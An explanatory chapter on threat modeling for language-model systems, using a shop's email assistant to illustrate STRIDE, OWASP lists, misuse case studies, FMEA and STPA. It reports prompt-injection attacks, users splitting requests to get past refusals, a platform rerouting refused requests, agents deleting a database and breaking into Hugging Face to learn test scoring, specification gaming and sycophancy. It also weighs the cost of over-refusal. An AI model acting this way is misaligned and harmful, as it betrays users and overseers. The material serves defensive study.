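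In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how well current methods work in a small company. In June 2025 they searched Scopus, an index of academic literature, and found 337 candidate papers. They cut these to 137 by title and abstract, then to eight by reading the full texts. They wanted methods that were designed for generative AI and had already been applied in a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study requirement to include a third method.

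All three methods date from 2024. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats to data, model, environment and process assets. ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) starts from the three targets in its name. ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets such as prompts to a data-flow diagram, and its software suggests threats from MITRE ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue.

The company's system closely resembles the shop's assistant. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports tailored to each client. The diagram has ten processes, three of which use language models, along with seven data stores, 27 data flows and two outside parties. The researchers limited the comparison to the AI-aided processes and the flows in and out of them. They list four such processes here, although their description of the system has three. They then matched each method's threats to OWASP's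 2025 list.

| OWASP 2025 category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | None | Four processes | Four processes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Four processes | Three outgoing flows | Four processes, three outgoing flows |
| 3. Supply chain | None | None | None |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | Four processes, five incoming flows | Four processes, five incoming flows | Five incoming flows, three outgoing flows |
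| 5. Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| 6. Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| 7. System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | None | None | None |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | Two processes | Two processes | Two processes |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, while ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn covered four each. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues credit ThreatFinderAI with the broadest support, but it improved on ADMIn only in detail, mainly by flagging more places where data could leak.

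All three methods missed the same five categories, and four of those concern what a system does with a model or its output. The methods worked best on hostile inputs and on secrets an attacker might extract. With ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI, the shop would probably have listed the white text in a complaint. It might well have missed the draft that runs code in a browser, the login that can delete orders and the wrong answer about the cake.

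A blank cell doesn't mean that the company's system had that weakness. The researchers compared the methods with a checklist, not with attacks that had succeeded, and left a category empty when the match was unclear. Other analysts might have filled a few cells, but filling all five empty rows would take a generous reading.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on seven qualities, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven, and did especially well on finding AI threats and on the effort needed for regular use. ADMIn scored lower than the other two on effectiveness, on revealing threats the team would have missed, on offering clear remedies and on fitting into existing work. The researchers suggest this is partly because much of ADMIn concerns attacks on models, and the company rents its models. All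 three methods scored worst on threats that involve people as well as technology.

The team found prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks the most valuable threats to learn about. "Prompt injection was a real eye-opener," one member wrote. For regular use, the team wanted templates, a short training session and a link to the ticketing system where they already track their work.

These ratings are first impressions from seven people on a single team, none of whom applied the methods. They had also read the coverage results before scoring, which may have raised ThreatFinderAI's scores. The study covers only one system, so it can't show how often other companies would find the same gaps, but it does give a team like the shop's good reason to check separately what happens to model output.

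### Two extensions of STRIDE

Two methods share the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani published the first in 2021 for machine learning in general. It follows assets such as training data and models from collection to deployment, asks how each could fail, and derives threats from the security property that the failure would break. The second is Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's method of 2026, which keeps the six STRIDE categories and gives each a new meaning for generative AI:

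| STRIDE category | 2026 STRIDE-AI version |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake model service collects users' prompts |
| Tampering | Poisoning of training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Missing records prevent anyone from tracing an output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Repeated questions recover private training data from the model |
| Denial of service | Costly inputs exhaust computing resources |
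| Elevation of privilege | A prompt gets past the model's safety training |

These versions can prompt useful ideas, but they are narrower than the originals. If the shop leaked an address, it would come from the order database, not the model's training data. The former partner is impersonating a customer's friend, not a model service. A team that used only the new meanings would miss both threats, so it should ask the old questions too.

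For a test, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz built a chatbot on Llama-3-8b, a small model by current standards, which answered questions about an invented company's products and read customer emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five groups of ten and ran each three times. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot left its role, revealed its standing instructions or produced forbidden content. The success rate was 80%. They then removed markup from retrieved documents and put labels around emails to mark them as outside text, and the rate fell to 15%. (The figures for the separate groups must be rounded, since 85% of 30 runs isn't a whole number.)

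The experiment is better evidence for the two fixes than for the catalogue. It didn't compare the method with ordinary STRIDE, or with a team that had no method, so we don't know whether the method helped find anything. A 15% success rate for attacks would also leave the shop poorly protected. If each attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about seven emails on average to get one through.

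*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These attacks include prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and subversion of the model's reasoning. This seems the better design for the shop because the team keeps the question about impersonation and gains one about tool calls.

ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several image-reading models examine a system diagram and propose threats, and another language model merges their answers. Bandara and colleagues made about 1,200 artificial diagrams with labelled threats, using two thirds to train the image-reading models and the rest for validation and testing. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also found poisoned context and an unsafe tool call.

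The ASTRIDE paper calls the platform accurate but gives no accuracy score for the test diagrams. The training records also show signs of overfitting, meaning that a model fits its training examples better than new ones. Until someone measures how many threats ASTRIDE misses on real systems, a team could use its suggestions to add to a threat list but shouldn't rely on them to show that the list is complete.

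### Speed, shared language and unknown attacks

Catalogues save teams from rediscovering known attacks, though the evidence here is small. A developer in the company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied said the team would not have caught data leakage through cloud services on its own. Eric wrote down three important risks before he opened the 2026 list. They matched four of its ten entries, but he had not thought of supply chains or poisoning. Using a catalogue can still be slow. An earlier evaluation by Scandariato and colleagues, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite, found STRIDE relatively slow to apply and prone to missed threats.

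Catalogues also give different organisations common terms, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as a "shared language". If the model company warns the shop about indirect prompt injection, the shop can look up the attack and its usual remedies. An appendix to the 2026 language model list maps its entries to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS. Anyone who uses OWASP's codes should include the year, because LLM05 changed from improper output handling in 2025 to data and model poisoning in 2026.

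The main objection to threat catalogues is that they can contain only known attacks. This applies most strongly to ATLAS and the OWASP lists, and ranking attacks by past incidents ties a list even more closely to the past. It applies less to STRIDE, because a team can ask who might gain an unauthorised power at arrow 11 without knowing the technique. The objection is a reason to look beyond the catalogue but not to skip it, because attackers can reuse old attacks and a team has little excuse for missing a published one.

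The shop's team could reduce the problem by first going through its map with the six STRIDE questions and its own knowledge of the business, and only then opening the OWASP lists and ATLAS to see what it had missed. If it started with the lists, it might stop looking for threats once it had ticked the last entry. No catalogue includes the fact that the shop caps each refund but not the number of refunds, and the employee who uses the assistant to write fake delivery notices doesn't fit comfortably into any of STRIDE's six categories or OWASP's ten risks for language model applications.

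## Deliberate misuse by users

To find misuse like the employee's fake delivery notices, a team has to work out how someone gets from a bad intention to a victim's loss, and what the assistant contributes along the way. It can't find this kind of misuse by looking for break-ins.

### From intention to harm

Microsoft suggests three questions about an adversary: who they are, what they are trying to achieve, and how the system could help them, intentionally or not. The last question is too broad for misuse, because a system may help a lot with one part of a scheme and not at all with the rest. It is easier to answer if the team lists the scheme's steps in order and notes, for each one, what the model adds over other means and where a safeguard could stop the scheme.

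Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a model's uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. The comparison matters because some help adds very little. For example, anyone can copy a genuine delivery notice from their own inbox, so an assistant that writes one gives a fluent English speaker almost nothing.

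Suppose the employee wants strangers' card details and picks customers of the shop who are expecting parcels.

| Step | Without the assistant | What the assistant adds | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find people who are waiting for a parcel | Look up orders one at a time | A long list from one request | Staff can look up only the order in the email they are answering |
| Write the notice | Copy a genuine one | Little in English, much more in a language the employee can't write | A rule that no draft may ask for card details |
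| Send it | Use a private email account | Nothing | Email companies' spam filters |
| Answer worried replies | Write each answer by hand | Quick, polite answers to hundreds of people | A limit on drafts that don't belong to a customer's email |
| Spend the money | Use the stolen card details | Nothing | Banks' fraud checks |

Making the model refuse to write scam emails may not stop this attack, because the fake notice can match a genuine one word for word until the employee adds a link, so a check on the draft would find nothing wrong. The list of names helps the employee more than the draft does, and the shop can withhold it by restricting order lookups, without having to guess anyone's motives. This only works if the employee can't export the same list from another program, which the team should check before concluding that the restriction stops the attack.

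### What AI companies have found

Most evidence about real misuse comes from companies that investigate their own users. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One closely resembles the employee's scheme but was far larger. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. Users paid to keep chatting.

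The studio hired real people for live video calls and social media follows, which Claude could not do, and mixed them into the same feed at a ratio of about one to three. Claude therefore mostly added scale, at the step where a fraudster has to keep a conversation going. In OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), fraud networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT in similar ways, for scripts, impersonation, translation and engaging victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that such actors typically combine AI with other tools.

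The dating apps were hard to stop from inside a conversation because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character.

Users can also get around refusals by splitting up the work. An Iranian actor who was building fake login pages and spying software made some openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten of them. The safeguards worked less consistently once the actor split the work into small tasks that each looked like normal web development. The shop may therefore learn more from a month of requests from one login than from any single request.

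A model can make one step of a harmful operation easier without the operation succeeding. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons for social media. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills in the US, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts that OpenAI found received little or no visible engagement.

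The reports on hacking are more worrying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. For the first time, Google also identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. Zero-day exploits target flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking. It concluded that high-risk actors now stand out for how well they orchestrate AI rather than for their technical skill.

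These reports show what people have tried, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Companies can describe only the misuse they detect, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. The companies also have reasons to look vigilant. Above all, a report on a fraudster who used AI can't show what the same fraudster would have managed without it, so measuring uplift requires a comparison group.

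### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, one of the most feared forms of misuse. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block harmful content, so the trial measured how much the models could help without this safeguard.

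Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and four hours of training in using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The main test was whether a participant could complete the central three of the five tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

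Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,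 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The uplift also varied by step. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with language models requested their first materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

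The trial was too small because the work turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks, so even the successful participants had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

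The trial's biggest limitation is now its age. It mostly tested models released by mid-2025, and the newest one arrived a few days before the trial ended. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn novices into competent virologists in 2025, but it can't show that the same is true of today's models.

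### Putting numbers on a chain

Trials like this are slow, and nobody can ethically run one on real ransomware or espionage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried estimating the uplift instead. The project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies four factors:

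expected yearly harm = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success. P is itself a product, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does:

P = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Suppose two shop employees a year try the delivery scam, each writes to 100 people, and each victim loses £300. Suppose also that half the notices get past spam filters, a tenth of the people who receive one believe it, and 40% of those hand over their card details. P is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the expected harm is 2 × 100 × 0.02 × £300 = £1,200 a year.

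If the assistant supplies a list of 1,000 names and makes the notices more convincing, so that 15% of recipients believe them, P rises to 0.03 and the expected harm to £18,000. This is 15 times the earlier figure, because the extra names multiply the harm by 10 and the better writing multiplies it by only 1.5. If the shop restricts order lookups so that each employee can again retrieve only 100 names, the expected harm falls to £1,800, even with the more convincing notices.

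Such figures aren't available for real attacks, so Murray and colleagues estimated them. They first used historical data to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. Nine cybersecurity specialists then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For every factor, each specialist gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study.

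The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution. A computer then repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Drawing every value from the same expert keeps a pessimist's answers together, whereas averaging each factor separately would hide how far apart the experts' overall views are. The resulting spread of possible losses reflects the experts' disagreement.

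In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. Estimated harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but part of the fall seems to come from the method. The estimates with AI covered narrower ranges than those without it and left out some of the rare, very expensive attacks, which lowers the average even if typical attacks stay the same.

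The human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together to calculate total harm, the human experts' figure for the increase in harm was much higher, in places more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

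The phishing result is weaker than it looks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate uses skill at solving hacking problems as a proxy for skill at writing fraudulent emails. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right. The method is more useful for finding which factor a team disagrees about. For example, two managers who disagree over the delivery scam may agree about the writing and differ only on how many names an employee could get.

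### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 the social network X began letting users edit pictures on the site with Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. Users replied to photographs of women, and in some cases of children, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly in the same conversation. Making such an image had previously required some skill or a specialist app, and publishing it was a separate step, but now users could do both with one short request.

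This misuse was easy to foresee. In 2019, an app called DeepNude offered to undress women in photographs. In August 2025, The Verge, a news site, reported that xAI's own video tool had generated topless footage of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. A team that applied Microsoft's three questions to the new editing function would have identified the threat within minutes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate, extrapolated from a sample, doesn't separate out images of real people who had not consented, but even a small fraction of the total would mean a very large number of victims.

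On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers, which made misuse easier to trace, but subscribers could still misuse the tool. Five days later X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after that still obtained sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations into X.

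Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature if they can't defend it without unacceptable harm to the people it affects. X could have launched the editing function without support for photographs of other people, and added that support once it had safeguards that worked.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must estimate and evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use, and adopt measures to manage them. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider must also describe the known or foreseeable risks in the instructions for use. A provider therefore cannot meet these duties just by prohibiting a harmful use in its terms of service.

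The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The shop's email assistant and a general image editor like Grok's would probably fall outside it. The European Commission opened its investigation into Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied the duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers should check the text in force before relying on any of these dates.

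### Who should prevent misuse, and at what cost

Rescorla (2026), a security engineer, argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Safeguards on company-hosted models are modestly effective, but these users can switch to open models, which anyone can download and alter. On this view, society should concentrate on the later steps of misuse, where the damage occurs. For the delivery scam, that would mean relying more on banks and email companies than on whoever trained the model.

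In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude's safety filter blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service covert access to AI models. The platform's developer built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

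In another case, a researcher working on bird flu strains adapted to mammals used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. Safeguards can therefore reduce uplift even when they don't stop a determined person. They can do much more against people who aren't determined, who probably included many of Grok's users. Those users clicked a button that X showed them, and few would have installed an open model to get the same picture.

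Responsibility can depend on what each party can see and change. A model's developer can train it to refuse and can spot patterns across thousands of accounts. The shop can't do either, but it knows that none of its staff need a list of 1,000 customers, which the developer can't know. Users are to blame for the harm they intend, but blaming them prevents little when they hide behind resellers and false names, as the dating app studio did. xAI and X were the least able to shift responsibility, because one company owned the model, the editing function and the site that published the images.

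Refusing more requests would also stop legitimate work. If the shop's assistant wrongly refused one draft in 200, staff would have to write 250 extra emails a day by hand, while the dishonest employee could reword the request. Rescorla notes that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives honest users a reason to try again. Repeated attempts are therefore a weaker sign of bad intent.

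The problem is more serious in science, where the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Two researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could have led to painkillers or to poisons, and Anthropic's filters let most of it through by design. The company concluded that a filter can't reliably identify intent in such fields and "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now favours blocking the most dangerous material for everyone and offering help with advanced biology only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This would spare many legitimate scientists a refusal but could shut out those without a recognised employer. The checks would also be a limited safeguard, because the chikungunya application came from a real research institute.

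## Unexpected behaviour without an attacker

A team can model deliberate misuse by starting from what an attacker wants and working forward. When nobody intends harm, the team has to start either from the ways the system's parts can fail or from the losses it most wants to avoid, and safety engineers have a method for each.

### Four kinds of unexpected behaviour

The most familiar kind of unexpected behaviour is confident error. A customer asks how long a kettle's guarantee lasts, and the assistant drafts "two years" because most of the shop's kettles have one that long. This kettle's guarantee lasts one year, but the draft's wording doesn't show that the answer was a guess. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, explains why this happens. Developers typically train models to produce text that resembles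 answers people rated highly, which is different from training them to recognise a question they can't answer.

An AI summary can mislead as much by leaving facts out as by inventing them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most comments were positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. In one case of invention, a patient's narrowed heart valve was described as "severe" in the summary but "moderate" in the record, which could have led a doctor to the wrong treatment.

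A model can also act beyond its task. If the shop's assistant is asked to find a customer's duplicate order, it might cancel the order as well. In a much more serious case in 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database.

The third kind is specification gaming, in which a system meets a measured target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. If the shop told its assistant to keep the number of open complaints low, the assistant could comply by paying everyone £10 or marking unsolved complaints as solved. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently did so to find out how a test was scored.

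Behaviour can also change after an update, as ChatGPT's did in 2025 when a new version of GPT-4o began to flatter users. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem "model swap discontinuity". The model changes overnight, while the checks around it remain tuned to the old one. Staff at the shop may have learned to check delivery dates first because drafts often get them wrong. If a new model gets the dates right but invents stock levels, they will look first at the wrong line.

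### Accidental misuse

People can turn an ordinary model error into harm without meaning to. Microsoft describes three common patterns of accidental misuse.

Users may overestimate the system by treating its output as expert judgement. For example, a customer writes to a shop that a cleaning product has burned their hand, and an employee asks the shop's AI assistant whether the burn needs hospital treatment. The answer may sound like a nurse's even though the shop built the assistant to discuss parcels.

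Unintended use happens when people use the system outside its purpose or assume it has safeguards that don't exist. An employee might paste a confidential supplier contract into the drafting page and ask what the shop has agreed to. Nobody has tested the assistant on contracts, and the text will end up in the logs, where engineers can read it.

Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong or incomplete. Even an employee who distrusts the assistant may send its drafts unread when there are 200 in the queue. Microsoft attributes overreliance mainly to designs that make errors hard to spot. If that is right, showing staff the order record beside each draft will help more than telling them to be careful, because they can then spot a wrong date in the 17 seconds they have.

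### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts by listing the ways each part of a system could fail, called failure modes, and then works out what each failure would lead to. Engineers have used the method since the 1940s, first for military technology (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI by linking each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. The failure modes it lists include tools that time out or change their interface, and the human causes include staff who don't know whom to tell about a problem.

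The team then gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect would be and occurrence (O) how often the failure happens. Detection (D) is easy to misread, because a high score means that people would probably not notice the failure in time. The traditional next step is to multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The shop's team might score three failures like this:

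| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refunds the wrong order | 4 | 6 | 8 | 192 |
| A draft greets the customer by the wrong name | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |
| A draft says that a cake contains no nuts when it does | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |

The possible death comes last, just below the wrong name. One reason is that multiplication gives the three scores equal importance, so a low occurrence score can cancel out a high severity score. The scores also only put things in order, so there is no sound basis for multiplying them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 3, but nobody has established that it is 3.3 times as bad. Lowering occurrence from 2 to 1 halves the RPN, while lowering it from 8 to 7 cuts it by an eighth, although both are one-step changes. If one team member persuades the others to raise the cake's detection score from 7 to 8, its RPN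 rises to 160 and it overtakes the wrong name.

The car industry, a heavy user of FMEA, no longer multiplies the scores. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that the joint handbook of the American and German industry associations replaced the RPN in 2019 with a table that turns each combination of scores into a high, medium or low priority for action. A simpler fix is to keep the RPN but review the most severe items separately, as *fNIRS in global child health research* did for a brain-imaging project in Bangladesh. The shop could do this in an afternoon, and it would review the cake first.

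Teams have begun to use FMEA on systems built around language models. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes software that rewrites heart scan reports for patients. Before testing it, the researchers predicted three failure modes to look for: invented clinical implications, omitted changes over time and misread numbers. In one report, the software still wrongly inferred that the patient had been treated with a pacemaker, an error close to the first prediction.

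Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, applied FMEA to a running system instead of a design. They gave an early-stage auditing agent 120 bundles of invented financial documents, some with planted errors, and recorded 220 runs. Their monitors could not distinguish the bundles with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in the connections between the agent's stages obscured every other signal. A team whose system has such faults should repair them before measuring how often the model is wrong.

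Boston and colleagues also replaced the detection score with exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads and how long its effects last. Fixed rules then sorted the findings by severity, sending 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones, about 2% of the total, to human reviewers. This greatly reduced the review work, but the reduction follows from the rules and doesn't show that the unreviewed findings were harmless.

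FMEA also depends on what the team can imagine. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as slow and heavily reliant on expert experience. In the study, physicists, engineers and software developers used four language models to suggest further failures in a radiotherapy planning tool. The shop could also ask a model to suggest failures, but its staff would still have to judge which were realistic.

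### STPA, applied to the refund

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses. It builds on the engineer Nancy Leveson's idea, developed in the early 2000s, that accidents in complex systems often happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to anything the people involved value. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. For the refund function, the shop could begin with two of each:

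- L-1: The shop loses money.
- L-2: A customer goes without money that the shop owes them.
- H-1: The shop has paid more than it owes on an order [L-1].
- H-2: The shop has paid less than it owes on an order [L-2].

An overpayment may do no harm if the customer returns the money, but it counts as a hazard because in the worst case the customer keeps it. "The model invents a refund" describes one cause of overpayment, not a hazard, and a team that wrote it down as the hazard might stop looking for other causes.

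**Control structure.** Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the shop, staff instruct the assistant and can switch off the refund tool. The assistant sends requests to the tool, which pays from the shop's account.

Drawing the feedback paths on the shop's map shows that one is missing. Arrow 11 carries refund requests from the model to the refund tool, but no arrow carries the result back. The tool doesn't update the order database either, so neither the assistant nor the staff can see what the shop has already paid, and only an engineer reading the logs would know.

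**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The team checks each one against the refund request:

| Kind | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The assistant issues no refund when a customer has returned a faulty kettle | H-2 |
| Giving the command | The assistant issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the order | H-1 |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant issues a refund before the customer has sent the kettle back | H-1 |
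| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | None, because a refund is a single payment | None |

The second kind includes commands with the wrong details, such as a refund of £5 when the shop owes £15. The fourth would matter if the shop paid customers £2 a day until a late parcel arrived, because the assistant could continue the payments after the parcel had arrived.

Each entry names the controller, the kind of action, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because whether a refund is harmful depends on when the assistant issues it. The context must also describe the actual situation, not the assistant's belief about it. "When the assistant wrongly concludes that the customer is owed money" describes a possible cause, and causes belong in the last step.

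Leveson and Thomas write that the four kinds are provably complete, but this doesn't guarantee that what a team lists under each kind is complete. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably find different hazards in the same material.

Finally, the team writes **loss scenarios**, which describe how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a customer writes on Monday about a faulty £30 kettle and the assistant refunds it. By Wednesday the money hasn't reached the customer's bank, so they write again. The assistant looks up the order, finds no record of a refund and pays another £30.

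The customer was honest and the model understood both emails. The database returned exactly what it held, and the refund tool stayed under its £50 limit. An FMEA could easily miss this case because no part failed. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) make the general point that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard.

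In a second type of scenario, the assistant issues a correct command and something goes wrong afterwards. For example, the assistant requests a refund that the shop owes, the payment software times out, and the assistant drafts a reply saying the money is on its way.

The team can turn each unsafe action into a rule by reversing it. Here, the assistant must not refund an order the shop has already refunded, but nobody can enforce that rule until the refund tool records its payments in the order database. The same analysis covers attacks, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask whether an adversary could cause each flaw on purpose. A fraudster who discovered the missing record could send the Wednesday email deliberately, and recording refunds would prevent both accidental and deliberate double refunds.

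### What STPA has found in language model systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, although each tool worked as intended and no attacker was involved.

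Doshi and colleagues used losses such as this one to derive rules that ordinary software could enforce. One rule bars an email from containing details private to anyone other than its recipient, and another requires an email to each person attending an event after every change to it. They then described the agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and had software search all sequences of steps up to a set length. The search soon found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent move meetings and tell people about the changes.

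The result applies to a simplified description of an agent, since Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real one. It also assumes that every piece of data is labelled correctly. If a calendar entry for the clinic were mislabelled "public", the leak would pass every check.

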